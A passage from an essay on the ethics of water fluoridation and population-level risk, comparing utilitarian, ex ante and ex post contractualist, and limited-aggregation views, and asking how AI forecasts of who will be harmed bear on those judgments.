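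Cohen and Locker call opting out of fluoridated water "effectively impossible", which is a slight exaggeration for people with money. Boiling water does not remove fluoride and ordinary jug filters remove little, but a reverse-osmosis filter removes most of it and typically costs a few hundred dollars, plus replacement parts. Bottled water at 50 cents a litre would cost a family of four about $1,460 a year if they used eight litres a day for drinking and cooking. With either option, the children would still drink tap water at school, and the family would eat food that other people had cooked in it. A town could make fluoride cheaper to avoid by offering free water from an unfluoridated well, although residents would have to carry it home. The third premise seems close to true for poor households and only partly true for rich ones.

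People also cannot avoid something they have never heard of. In a 2008 survey cited by the Canadian ethics group, only 45% of adults had heard or read about water fluoridation. Shakeri and Kugathasan see an implicit deception here, since people do not usually think of drinking water as treatment. "Deception" is too strong for a policy that a council has debated in public, but printing the fluoride level on every water bill would cost very little.

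The fourth premise is the weakest. Cross and Carton argue that fluoridation is unlawful medical research under the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors, because nobody has properly tested the chemicals. But seventy years of routine fluoridation are not much like an experiment, however patchy the evidence. Cross and Carton also say that European Union human rights law makes the practice illegal. Yet Ireland, an EU member, has fluoridated its water since the 1960s, and about 71% of its people live in places with fluoridated supplies, according to *Fluoride And Caring for Children's Teeth (FACCT)*.

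A doctor can ask each patient separately and treat only those who agree, but a waterworks supplies the same water to everyone. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore give each resident a veto over what everyone else drinks. If each of the 1,000 people in the town example were 99% likely to agree to fluoridation, independently of the rest, the chance of them all agreeing would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The Canadian ethics group adds that even if every current resident agreed, visitors, commuters and people who moved in later would have had no say. Patel and colleagues conclude that rules designed for the clinic put too much weight on individual rights when applied to whole populations.

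The objectors may still have a complaint, because they are swallowing something they would rather not, for the sake of their own health or other people's. This argument shows that fluoridation needs a justification, and a better one if the benefit is small or the risk uncertain, but it does not rule out a sufficient justification. Whether a vote or some other procedure could replace each person's consent is a separate question.

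Some people fear that accepting fluoride in water means accepting any other additive. Shakeri and Kugathasan describe proposals to add statins, which lower cholesterol, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu's suggestion that governments might one day add drugs that improve thinking. The best answer is to judge each substance separately. Statins, for example, can cause side effects in people who gain little from them, and doctors can easily prescribe them to those who need them.

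### Stopping is also a decision for others

Removing fluoride from the water, like adding it, changes what everyone drinks, including toddlers, without each person's consent. In December 2026, Hamilton, Ontario, told its councillors that it would stop fluoridating most of its supply by the end of the year because a global shortage had left it unable to buy the chemical. The City of Hamilton's *Pause in Drinking Water Fluoridation* (2026) says that fluoridation matters most to people who face barriers to preventive dental care, and that health staff will look for ways to give more help to the groups with the most dental disease.

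The two decisions are still not quite symmetrical. After fluoridation stops, anyone who wants fluoride can buy a tube of toothpaste for a few dollars, but avoiding fluoride in the water may require a costly filter. Stopping also doesn't put anything into people's bodies, and many people think it is worse to impose a risk than to withdraw a benefit. But toothpaste helps only those who use it, and small children depend on adults for that. If parents reliably brushed every child's teeth, there would be much less reason to fluoridate water.

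Nobody knows exactly how much harm stopping fluoridation does. Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues found only one eligible study on the question and could draw no conclusion from it. The Canadian ethics group cites a 2016 comparison of two Alberta cities, which found that decay in baby teeth increased more in Calgary after it stopped fluoridating in 2011 than in Edmonton, which had continued. In a 2021 plebiscite, Calgary's voters chose to bring fluoride back, and the city resumed fluoridation in 2025.

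### Advice from two ethics bodies

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a British report, rejects an absolute ban on adding anything to the water supply. It recommends judging any such policy by the balance of risks and benefits, whether a less intrusive alternative could achieve the same result, and the role of consent where there may be harm. It concludes that local and regional democratic procedures should decide whether to fluoridate, because the need for fluoridation and attitudes to it vary from place to place.

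The Canadian ethics group reached a similar view eleven years later. It was asked whether a government may override individual consent to benefit the population, and whether it may withhold a beneficial measure because of unknown risks. The group thought there were good arguments on both sides. School toothbrushing programmes and fluoride varnish are less coercive because parents can decline them, but they depend on people taking part. The group thought the case for overriding individual choice would be stronger if these measures turned out to work less well than fluoridation. Given the state of the evidence, it suggested that the most ethical course may be an open democratic decision, with public education beforehand and a real chance to challenge the plan.

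Fluoridation now has a harder time passing the Nuffield Council's test about alternatives, because its benefit looks small in countries where most people use fluoride toothpaste, and a programme aimed at the children with the most decay might prevent more decay without involving anyone else. Janet Clarkson, a co-author of the 2024 review, says in Cochrane's *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past* (2024) that fluoridation does not address underlying causes such as high sugar consumption. However, a targeted programme has to find the children and keep paying staff to treat them, and no one has yet done the comparison with fluoridation that would settle the matter.

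### Courts, states and city councils

In the United States, campaigners asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2016 to ban fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and sued when it refused. In September 2024 a federal judge, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk of lower IQ in children and ordered the EPA to begin making rules to address that risk. Courthouse News quotes Chen's statement that the finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health". He based the ruling on the margin of safety. Regulators often want a harmful dose to be at least ten times what people receive, and 1.5 milligrams per litre is only about twice 0.7.

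An appeals court threw out the order on May 21, 2026, without deciding whether fluoridation is safe. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, the judges held that Chen had taken over the case by waiting for new science and then holding a second trial on evidence the parties had not originally chosen to present. They told Chen to decide the case again using only the first trial's record, and to consider whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, stressed in E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* that the EPA had not challenged the factual basis for the finding of risk. In August the plaintiffs, led by Food & Water Watch (2026), asked for 60 more days to petition the Supreme Court.

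The EPA has begun its own review of fluoride, which was not due until 2030. In August 2026 it published a plan for working out how much fluoride causes fluorosis or lowers children's IQ (EPA, 2026). The results could lead it to revise the legal maximum, which has been 4 milligrams per litre since 1986. States and local governments, not the EPA, decide whether to add fluoride.

Some states have taken the decision away from local governments. Utah banned fluoridation from May 2025 and Florida from July 2025. By May 2026, Beveridge & Diamond had counted bills for similar bans in ten other states, while legislatures in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota had rejected them. *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down* (Terrell, 2026), an article in a magazine that opposes fluoridation, blames dental and public health groups for weakening or defeating such bills.

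Local politicians have also appealed to individual choice. The city council of Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 in September 2026 to stop fluoridating its water. Charniak (2026) reports in *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride* that members in the majority thought the city should not force fluoride on residents. When Davie County, North Carolina, stopped in August after conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies, officials also argued for individual choice, according to Blythe (2026) in *Davie County ends water fluoridation after supply chain problems*. Other places have more practical reasons. In Cheney, Washington, the question arose because the city needs money for its pipes and for removing PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial pollutants.

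A local vote at least lets residents argue with the people who decide, and reverse the decision later, as Calgary did. The Utah ban removed that option, even in Salt Lake County, where voters had approved fluoridation in 2000.

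## Does a person harmed by a beneficial policy have a complaint?

A vote showing that most residents want fluoride in their water does not settle whether a child whose teeth come out marked has a complaint. A complaint is a person's objection to a policy because of what it does to them. The ten residents who lose 50 each under policy A are obvious candidates. Utilitarians think these losses are already fully counted in the total. Contractualists, who ask whether we could justify a policy to each person separately, reject this view, but they disagree among themselves about cases where nobody knows beforehand who will lose.

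### The utilitarian answer

Utilitarians hold that we should do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. A utilitarian council would count the ten's full loss of 500 units, giving each unit the same weight as a unit of everyone else's gains, which total 990. On this view, the ten have been unlucky, but nobody has wronged them.

The best case for this answer appeals to equality. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes R. M. Hare's argument that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, just as a prudent person gives equal weight to their own present and future interests. If a council refused to count the 990 gains because each is small, it would have to tell every winner that their unit of welfare makes no difference, even though it is as real as any unit the ten lose.

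Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, adds that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one. Someone who looks only for the strongest single complaint finds the same complaint in both cases, and needs a further reason to care about the other four victims. Likewise, if A made twenty people in the town worse off by 50 each, rather than ten people, no individual's complaint would be stronger.

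### Separate persons

The best-known objection comes from John Rawls. As *Rawls's Political Ontology* (2005) explains, he accepted that a person's later gains can make up for their earlier sacrifices, but denied that one person's gains can make up for another's sacrifices in the same way. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

A person who gains 1 on each of 990 days and loses 50 on each of ten others has a net gain of 490, the same total as under policy A. That person has both the gains and the losses, whereas the ten people harmed in the town have only losses. Robert Nozick similarly thought that using one person for another's benefit shows too little respect for the fact that the person used has a separate life.

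Utilitarians have a fair reply to one version of this objection. Rawls may have meant that they reached their view by treating society as one enormous person. If so, he has rebutted only one argument for it, according to *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem, for instance, starts from each person's own prospects and never merges them. But Rawls may instead have meant that trade-offs between lives call for different treatment from trade-offs within one life, however utilitarians reached their view. The essay considers three possible reasons for this: the losers get nothing in return, utilitarians treat people as interchangeable, and small benefits should not add up to outweigh a great harm.

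The charge that utilitarianism treats people as interchangeable seems the easiest to answer. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell concedes that this is true of some versions but denies that it is true of all. A utilitarian can choose A while caring about each of the ten for their own sake and regretting what A does to them.

The objection to adding up different people's gains and losses is harder to dismiss. C. S. Lewis, whom Rüger (2018) quotes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagined two people in a room with equally bad toothaches. We may say that the room contains twice as much pain, but nobody in it feels twice as much. Lewis was right, though a dentist who could treat either those two or one patient in another room would still have reason to treat the two. Most critics of utilitarianism accept that numbers matter when the losses are equal, but deny that enough small gains can outweigh one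 person's very large loss.

### Scanlon's contractualism

T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory around this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that an action is permissible only if some principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. Three rules govern the test:

- People may object only on their own behalf. Nobody can appeal to the total, or to what a group suffers together.
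- An objection has to rest on reasons that anyone in that position would have, such as bodily injury, and not on one individual's peculiar tastes.
- It is unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else.

So we compare complaints one against one, and choose the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest.

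*Costa, cancer and coronavirus* (John and Curran, 2021) gives a version of Scanlon's example in which an engineer's arm is trapped in broadcasting equipment during the World Cup final. The only way to save the arm is to interrupt the match for 15 minutes, which would frustrate a billion viewers for a combined total of about 28,500 years. A contractualist would still stop the broadcast, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the engineer's.

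John and Curran apply the idea to pandemic lockdowns. They imagine that the British government has found that a lockdown's benefits slightly outweigh its disadvantages. A representative of Costa Coffee then presents excellent survey evidence that enough people miss their daily coffee to reverse the result. John and Curran think the government should disregard this evidence, because annoyance about coffee is irrelevant to a decision about life and death, however many people feel it. They think children's loss of basic schooling is certainly relevant.

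We can measure each resident's complaint against a policy by how much better off they would be under the other one. Each of the ten would be 50.3 better off under B, and each of the 990 would be 0.7 better off under A. If everyone knows who the ten are, a contractualist therefore chooses B, and would still choose it if A benefited a million more people.

Still, not everyone harmed by a policy can block it. If every alternative to A, including doing nothing, made some other resident lose 80, the ten would still lose just as much under A, but they could not reasonably reject it.

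### Mass Vaccination

Real policies rarely come with a list of the people they will harm. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, devised an example to work out what contractualists should say about risk. A virus will kill one million children unless we produce a vaccine, and we can produce only one. Rüger discusses three options:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
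- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

Let a life in full health be worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives each child a value of 8. Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, but we should expect about 1,000 of the one million children to die. The chance that every child survives Vaccine 2 is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is less than 1 in 10^400.

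On the ex post view, we look at the outcome and give full weight to the complaint of whoever does worst in it. Some child will die under Vaccine 2 and lose a life worth 8 that Vaccine 1 would have saved. A child who would have been fine with Vaccine 2 loses only 2 under Vaccine 1. The first child's complaint is stronger, so we should choose Vaccine 1, even though it will leave a million children with a paralysed leg.

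On the ex ante view, a child's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a 0.1% risk of death gives a child a complaint only a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Every child has better prospects with Vaccine 2 than with Vaccine 1, so they all have a complaint against Vaccine 1 and none has a complaint against Vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 is different because 1,000 identified children face certain death.

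| Choice between | Highest expected total | Ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines 1 and 2 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccines 1 and 3 | Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccines 2 and 3 | Equal | Vaccine 2 | Probably equal |

Frick defends the ex ante verdicts with an argument from the single-person case. Suppose Ann is the only child at risk. Anyone who cared only about her would give her Vaccine 2, because 9.99 is better than 8. Every other child faces the same odds, so the same reasoning applies to each, and we can split the decision about a million children into a million decisions like Ann's. If a child then dies, we can honestly tell the parents that we did what was best for that child given what anyone knew.

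The argument supports the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any other option does. This principle is a version of the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, so contractualists who accept it share a premise with the best-known argument for adding up welfare.

Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post view in 1998 by arguing that when we know a policy will harm someone, that person's complaint has full weight even if we don't know who it will be. Frick objects that this treats similar cases differently. If Ann were the only child and died after taking Vaccine 2, she would have had no complaint about the choice. It would be odd if a child among the million had a complaint merely because someone else would have died if she had survived.

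### What if nobody knows who the ten are?

Suppose each resident of the town is equally likely to be one of the ten. Each person's expected gain is then 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 under policy A, compared with 0.3 under B. If the units already allow for people's dislike of risk, everyone has reason to prefer A. On the ex ante view, the ten therefore have no complaint against A, even after losing 50 each. On the ex post view they do, because we knew from the start that someone would have a complaint of 50.3 against A, while nobody has a complaint of more than 0.7 against B.

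The figure of 0.49 is A's total of 490 divided by 1,000. When everyone faces the same odds, each person's prospect equals the average, so the policy with the highest total also offers everyone the best prospect. In such cases an ex ante contractualist always agrees with a utilitarian, which is awkward for a theory meant to protect individuals from the pursuit of the greatest total.

Ex ante contractualists and utilitarians disagree when the odds are unequal. Suppose that all ten people harmed by A will come from one street of 20 people. Each person on that street has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 50, an expected loss of 24.5. Each of them now has a complaint of 24.8 against A, while nobody else has a complaint of more than 0.7 against B. An ex ante contractualist therefore switches to B, while a utilitarian still chooses A because its total is still 490.

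### The trouble with judging by outcomes

Every so often, a part falls off an aeroplane and injures somebody on the ground. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will suffer one. One of the victims is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. No passenger's wish to travel is as weighty as an arm, so the ex post view seems to forbid air travel. On the ex ante view each person on the ground has only a one-in-a-million complaint, and the planes can fly. (What anyone owes Jeb afterwards is another matter.)

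Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, points out that banning activities such as air travel would also lead to deaths. This may justify allowing air ambulances and flights carrying medicine, but it is a weak argument for allowing holiday flights.

Vaccination raises a similar problem, though only for some vaccines. While polio was spreading, the oral vaccine paralysed a few children, but the disease would have paralysed many more without it. The worst complaints on each side were equally strong, and Scanlon allows numbers to break ties, so an ex post contractualist could support the vaccine. But the ex post view seems to rule out a vaccine that will kill one child in a large population if the disease it prevents harms many children without killing any.

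The view can also require measures that nobody wants. One example is the precaution that would save thirty people out of 300 million but take ten minutes of everyone's time, which is more than it adds to their life expectancy. Each of the thirty could complain of losing their life if it were not adopted, and nobody could complain of losing more than ten minutes if it were. So the ex post view favours the precaution, even though it makes everyone's prospects worse.

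Rüger, who prefers the ex post view, observes that its supporters could appeal to overall welfare in extreme cases. They could still choose Vaccine 2, arguing that a million paralysed legs is too great a loss. But he has misgivings about this move. If supporters turn to utilitarianism whenever their own theory has an unwelcome implication, that theory contributes little to their decisions.

### John on the prevention paradox

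The ex ante view works much better for ordinary prevention. The seat-belt rule improves every resident's prospects by 0.3, so we can justify it to each of them without mentioning the population. John argues that the ex ante view matches our intuitions in many cases of Rose's prevention paradox, however we interpret probability.

It also takes account of how a policy spreads its risks. John and Curran compare two ways of achieving some social benefit, such as fluoridating a water supply. One exposes ten people to a one-in-ten risk of death, and the other exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk. Either way, we should expect one death. But the strongest complaint against the first is 100,000 times as strong as the strongest against the second, and most people would agree that concentrating the risk on ten people is worse.

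John doubts that the ex ante view can fit all our moral intuitions. Suppose we could either remove a one-in-ten risk of death from ten people or remove a one-in-a-million risk from 100 million people. The first option would save about one life and the second about 100. But each of the ten has a stronger individual complaint than any of the 100 million, so a strict ex ante contractualist would choose the first option and let about 100 people die to save one. John concludes that the ex ante view cannot be a complete ethics of risk, but that any complete ethics of risk has to take it into account.

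### Does the ex ante view let aggregation back in?

Rüger thinks that the ex ante view permits the very thing contractualists set out to avoid. In his example, a villain puts 26 hostages into separate opaque boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 are made of extra-heavy glass. We must tell him either to shoot at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside, or to shoot at the other 25, in which case flying glass would disfigure those hostages and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage's expected value is:

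- if he shoots at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62
- if he shoots at the other 25: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52

The ex ante Pareto principle implies that we should have him kill the person in the ordinary box to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury.

The answer depends on the number of hostages. With fewer than 20 people in the heavy boxes, the same calculation would favour shooting at those boxes, although the injuries on each side would not change. The same is true of the town. If A still cost ten people 50 each but benefited only 700 others, each resident's prospect would be about 0.28, and B would be better for everyone. With another 19 winners, A would come out ahead, even though nobody's possible loss would have changed and the new winners would gain only 1 each.

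Frick accepts this consequence and calls it counting the numbers without aggregating. He can say that more winners improve each person's odds, which is a reason each person can recognize on their own behalf. I don't think this is a trick, since a hostage who cared only about himself would want the villain to shoot at the ordinary box. But it will do little to reassure a contractualist who wanted to protect the person in that box.

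The ex ante view can also err in the other direction. In a case from Reibetanz that Suikkanen discusses, 100 labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but you would catch pneumonia if you did. The mine would harm whoever hit it ten times as much as the pneumonia would harm you. Each labourer has a 1% risk of hitting it, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. On the ex ante view, you may therefore leave the mine in place, although one of the labourers is certain to be badly hurt.

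Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because everyone might welcome in advance a rule that would treat a few people terribly. For example, a rule could select a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, and most of us could expect to gain from the research. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage that involves someone's voluntary action. The experiment rule fails this test at the stage where doctors experiment on someone who is refusing. Frick's answer works well for policies with such a stage, but a vaccine or a water additive may harm someone without anyone having to confront the victim.

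A newer objection concerns people whose outcomes are linked. Ossenkopp, in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, starts with a vaccine that saves people from losing a finger but carries a tiny risk of death. If the risk is small enough, vaccination is in everyone's interest, whatever the population size. In a second case, the vaccine kills anyone with gene X, and exactly ten inhabitants have it, but nobody knows which ten. In a large enough population, each person's risk is just as small, so the ex ante verdict is the same, but many people find it much harder to accept. Ossenkopp attributes this to a conflict of interest that the equal prospects hide, and he proposes a version of the ex ante view that accounts for how one person's outcome depends on another's.

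Policy A has the same structure, because exactly ten residents lose. But the residents' risks are only weakly linked. If you learned that one neighbour was safe, your own risk would rise only from 1% to 10/999, or about 1.001%. If each resident instead faced an independent 1% risk, the chance that nobody would lose would be about 1 in 23,000. It is hard to believe that such a small difference decides whether A is permissible.

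Perhaps it matters more that the gene has already determined who will die. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that people whose fate is already fixed have a full complaint even if nobody can identify them, whereas people facing a genuinely random process do not have a full complaint. On that view, we would need to know how policy A harms the ten people, as well as how many it harms.

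### Suikkanen's combined view

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) thinks that contractualists have no good way to avoid aggregation. She argues that many of their principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to everyday risks.

Suikkanen tries to avoid this problem by letting people object to both the risks they lived under and the harm they suffered, while judging policies by their outcomes. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head and the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain about the risk. If it does fire, Smith has a second complaint about the harm. Contractualists have always allowed one person's complaints to be added together, because those complaints all belong to the same life.

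A simple version with numbers shows how this might work. Let the harm be the amount by which someone would have done better under the alternative, and let the risk be that amount multiplied by its probability. Suppose that risk counts k times as much as harm. The strongest complaints are then:

- against Vaccine 2, from a child who dies: 8 + 0.008k
- against Vaccine 1, from a child who would have been fine: 2 + 1.998k
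- against policy A, from one of the ten: 50.3 + 0.503k
- against policy B, from one of the 990: 0.7 + 0.693k

Vaccine 2 is the right choice if k is above about 3, but A is the right choice only if k is above 261. So someone who gives risk a lot of weight can accept Vaccine 2 and still reject A. This position seems attractive, since Vaccine 2 spares each child a serious disability, while A offers most people very little.

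It is hard to say what k should be. Suikkanen shows that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts we find plausible, and he counts this in its favour. But this also means that someone who doesn't already know whether A is acceptable can't use the theory to find out. On this view, a child with a paralysed leg also seems to have two complaints about the same thing, one about the harm and one about a risk that was certain to come about.

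### Limited aggregation

Another way to reject A without banning aeroplanes is to add up some claims but not others. In 1990 an Oregon commission ranked treatments for Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, by cost per year of healthy life gained. It placed capping teeth above treating appendicitis, which can kill. Public outrage led the state to abandon the ranking (Voorhoeve 2018, *Balancing small against large burdens*). Many economists would fix the ranking by giving extra weight to people with severe illnesses, but with any finite weight, enough capped teeth would still outweigh saving a life.

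In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) proposes that a claim should count only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. We should then satisfy the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by strength. A claim is strong enough if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. For example, someone with a single dose of medicine may use it to avoid becoming paraplegic, even if a stranger will die without it, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. But no number of headaches can outweigh a death, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

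In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% gave this pair of answers, but the respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Voorhoeve estimates that about a fifth of people held a similar combination of views in a larger American study whose participants were chosen to represent the population. He treats that figure as a minimum because even the smallest harm in the study, a paralysed foot, was fairly serious. He also considers whether people give such answers only because they have a poor sense of large numbers, but finds no good evidence yet that they do.

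If everyone knows who the ten are, the town's decision depends entirely on whether the small claims count. The 990 have claims of 0.7 each, 693 in all, and the ten have claims of 50.3 each, 503 in all, so the town should choose A if the small claims count and B otherwise. It would be hard to defend keeping 0.7 when a stranger would lose more than seventy times as much, which suggests that the small claims do not count and B is right. If the ten lost only 2 each, the small claims probably would count, and A would win easily.

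Somewhere between those two cases, a tiny change in what the ten lose must reverse the decision. Joe Horton also argues that any version of limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". On some versions, for example, the losing side can win even after we add more and stronger claims to the other side. Hart disputes this in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Even if Hart is right, Voorhoeve's principle covers only choices whose outcomes are certain, so it needs a further rule for risk. John and Curran combine limited aggregation with the ex ante view. But when nobody knows who the ten are, everyone's prospects are better under A, so there are no competing claims to compare.

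## What changes when an AI can predict who will be harmed?

Everyone's prospects are better under policy A only if everyone runs about the same risk. An AI that could compare medical records, addresses and past outcomes might be able to tell the residents apart. If someone's chance of being one of the ten is p, their expected gain under A is

(1 − p) − 50p = 1 − 51p.

At the average risk of 1%, that is 0.49. It falls below B's 0.3 once p passes about 1.4%, and once p passes about 2%, the person would do better if the town did nothing.

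Even a poor predictor can raise some people's estimated risk past 1.4%. Suppose it divides the town into two halves, and the half it rates as riskier contains seven of the ten people who will be harmed, instead of the five expected by chance. Each person in that half has a 1.4% risk and expects 0.286 under A, so half the town has a slight reason to prefer B.

A may still be the right choice at this point. Ex ante contractualists compare the strongest complaints on each side. A person in the riskier half would be 0.014 better off under B, whereas a person in the safer half, with a risk of 0.6%, would be 0.394 better off under A. The verdict changes as the predictor improves. A resident who is certain to be safe has a complaint of 0.7 against B, and anyone with a risk above about 2.7% has a stronger complaint than that against A. A utilitarian who has to apply one policy to the whole town still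 chooses A. (If the town could exempt people at high risk, utilitarians would want the predictions too.)

### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is a person we know in advance will be harmed. A statistical victim is one of an expected number of people whose identities nobody knows. The economist Thomas Schelling described this difference in 1968, in a passage that Żuradzki (2018) quotes in *The normative significance of identifiability*. Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, many strangers will send money for her. If Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, and a few more patients will die as a result, hardly anyone will donate. In later experiments, people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen, even if they knew they would never learn anything about that person.

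Frick argues that this preference is partly justified. He imagines a miner, Jones, who will die without a costly rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and each of the others would gain only a two-point reduction in risk. Rüger replies that this reasoning favours Jones because he has the strongest claim, so it gives no reason to prefer an identified person when claims are equal. Frick concedes that we should let Jones die if enough other miners were at risk.

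### Lost test results and painted boxes

The third vaccine in Mass Vaccination was certain to fail 1,000 children whom doctors could identify from their genes. In Rüger's variation, the doctors have tested all one million children and found exactly 1,000 with the gene, but a computer failure has erased the names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1% risk of death, so the ex ante view permits a vaccine that it would forbid if the doctors still had the names.

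Rüger thinks a computer failure cannot make that much difference. Suppose there were two such vaccines, each certain to fail a different group of 1,000 unknown children. We might as well choose at random. If technicians then recovered the names of the children our chosen vaccine would fail, it would be wrong to switch, because that would save those children by condemning 1,000 others who are just as real.

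He makes the same point with the villain who shoots at glass boxes. If the glass is clear, we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, and contractualists agree that we should save her life and let the other 25 suffer disfiguring cuts. If the boxes are painted, the ex ante view implies that we should have the villain shoot at Zeta's box. A good predictor reveals who would be harmed, as removing the paint would. It can therefore make a policy impermissible on the ex ante view without changing what the policy does to anyone. Suikkanen counts this sensitivity to information about identity among that view's main problems.

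### Is there a duty to look?

Frick limits how much we have to find out. He imagines an enormously expensive test that could show which children a vaccine will fail. He thinks we could still justify the vaccine to each child without running it, given reasonable limits on what we should spend to learn more about them. If the test were simple and free, the children it would pick out could object as though we already knew who they were. Żuradzki complains that the permissibility of a vaccine would then depend on the price of a test, and perhaps on how curious the decision-maker is.

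Predicting who will be harmed is getting cheaper. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) note in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* that language models can infer where people live, what they earn and what sex they are from their writing, far more cheaply than human readers could. Forecasting who will suffer under a new policy is harder, but once a government holds the relevant records, each further forecast costs little. A planner who relies on Frick's proviso would therefore have to keep asking whether her ignorance of who will be harmed is still excusable.

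Suppose a mayor suspects that a cheap forecast would identify the ten and oblige her to choose B. If she cancels it to keep choosing A, she cannot honestly tell the ten that she did her best for each of them. Steuwer describes a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. She could reason that they have identical prospects and therefore identical interests. Steuwer thinks the doctor would be deceiving herself, since she knows that the treatment will help one of them at the other's expense.

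Two other approaches make the forecast irrelevant but lead to opposite decisions. One, which Żuradzki associates with Harsanyi, requires public officials to act as if they did not know who anyone was, even when they do. Every resident then counts as having a 1% risk, so the mayor should choose A. Under the other, from Voorhoeve and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, officials should decide as they would with full information. The mayor already knows that ten people would turn out to have very strong complaints, so she should choose B without waiting for their names.

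The council also has honest reasons not to look at a forecast. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Predicting* (2024), a British report on using AI to forecast people's health from their genes, warns that such data can expose people to discrimination and reveal information about their relatives. These risks are good reasons to restrict who sees a forecast but poor reasons to choose A, because the council can protect everyone's privacy just as well if it chooses B.

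### Bad luck or a settled fate?

On Steuwer's view, a prediction does not give anyone a new complaint. A complaint depends on the person's objective chance of harm, which exists in the world and is not merely our uncertainty about it. Two cases he takes from Michael Otsuka show the difference. In both, the government can avert a disaster either by a method that makes Bob Johnson, a Florida man, lose his leg or by one that kills exactly one of 40 million Californians.

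In the first case, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already exists and is certain to die, so their complaint outweighs Bob's. In the second, a giant roulette wheel drops a ball on one Californian at random. Before the wheel spins, nobody faces more than a 1-in-40-million chance of death, so the government may spare Bob's leg. Steuwer imagines the president justifying the decision to the victim. The president can address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" without knowing their name, and learning it would tell her nothing morally important. But if she addresses whoever the ball will hit, she is not yet speaking to any particular person.

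A vaccine that kills through a random mutation therefore leaves its victims unlucky, while one that kills everyone with a certain gene dooms them from the start, even if the death toll is the same. Steuwer borrows the philosopher John Broome's idea that someone who loses a fair draw has less to complain about than someone who never had a chance of winning. If he is right, an AI's success at predicting who will be harmed is evidence about what kind of policy A is. If the AI can reliably pick out the ten from records made before the policy began, that suggests their fate was more or less settled. If A harms people by pure chance, no amount of data will reveal in advance who they are.

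Steuwer also appeals to a story about a Second World War air base in the Pacific, though Anatol Rapoport, who told it, could not vouch for it. In the story, only one pilot in four survived his missions. Sending half the pilots on one-way flights with extra bombs would have let the other half stay at home, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer thinks an objection to dooming people best explains the refusal. Others may conclude that the refusal was a terrible mistake, since three-quarters of the pilots died instead of half.

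Another difficulty is that physics may determine everything in advance, in which case every victim is doomed. Steuwer answers that the relevant chances are at the level of people and their choices. Nobody can choose to flip a coin with exactly the force that makes it land heads, so the result is still a matter of chance for anyone deciding whether to flip it. He says the same of car accidents. But a system that forecast accidents from people's habits and routes would also operate at this level, and the more accurate it became, the fewer accidents we could attribute to chance.

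### A gun and a box

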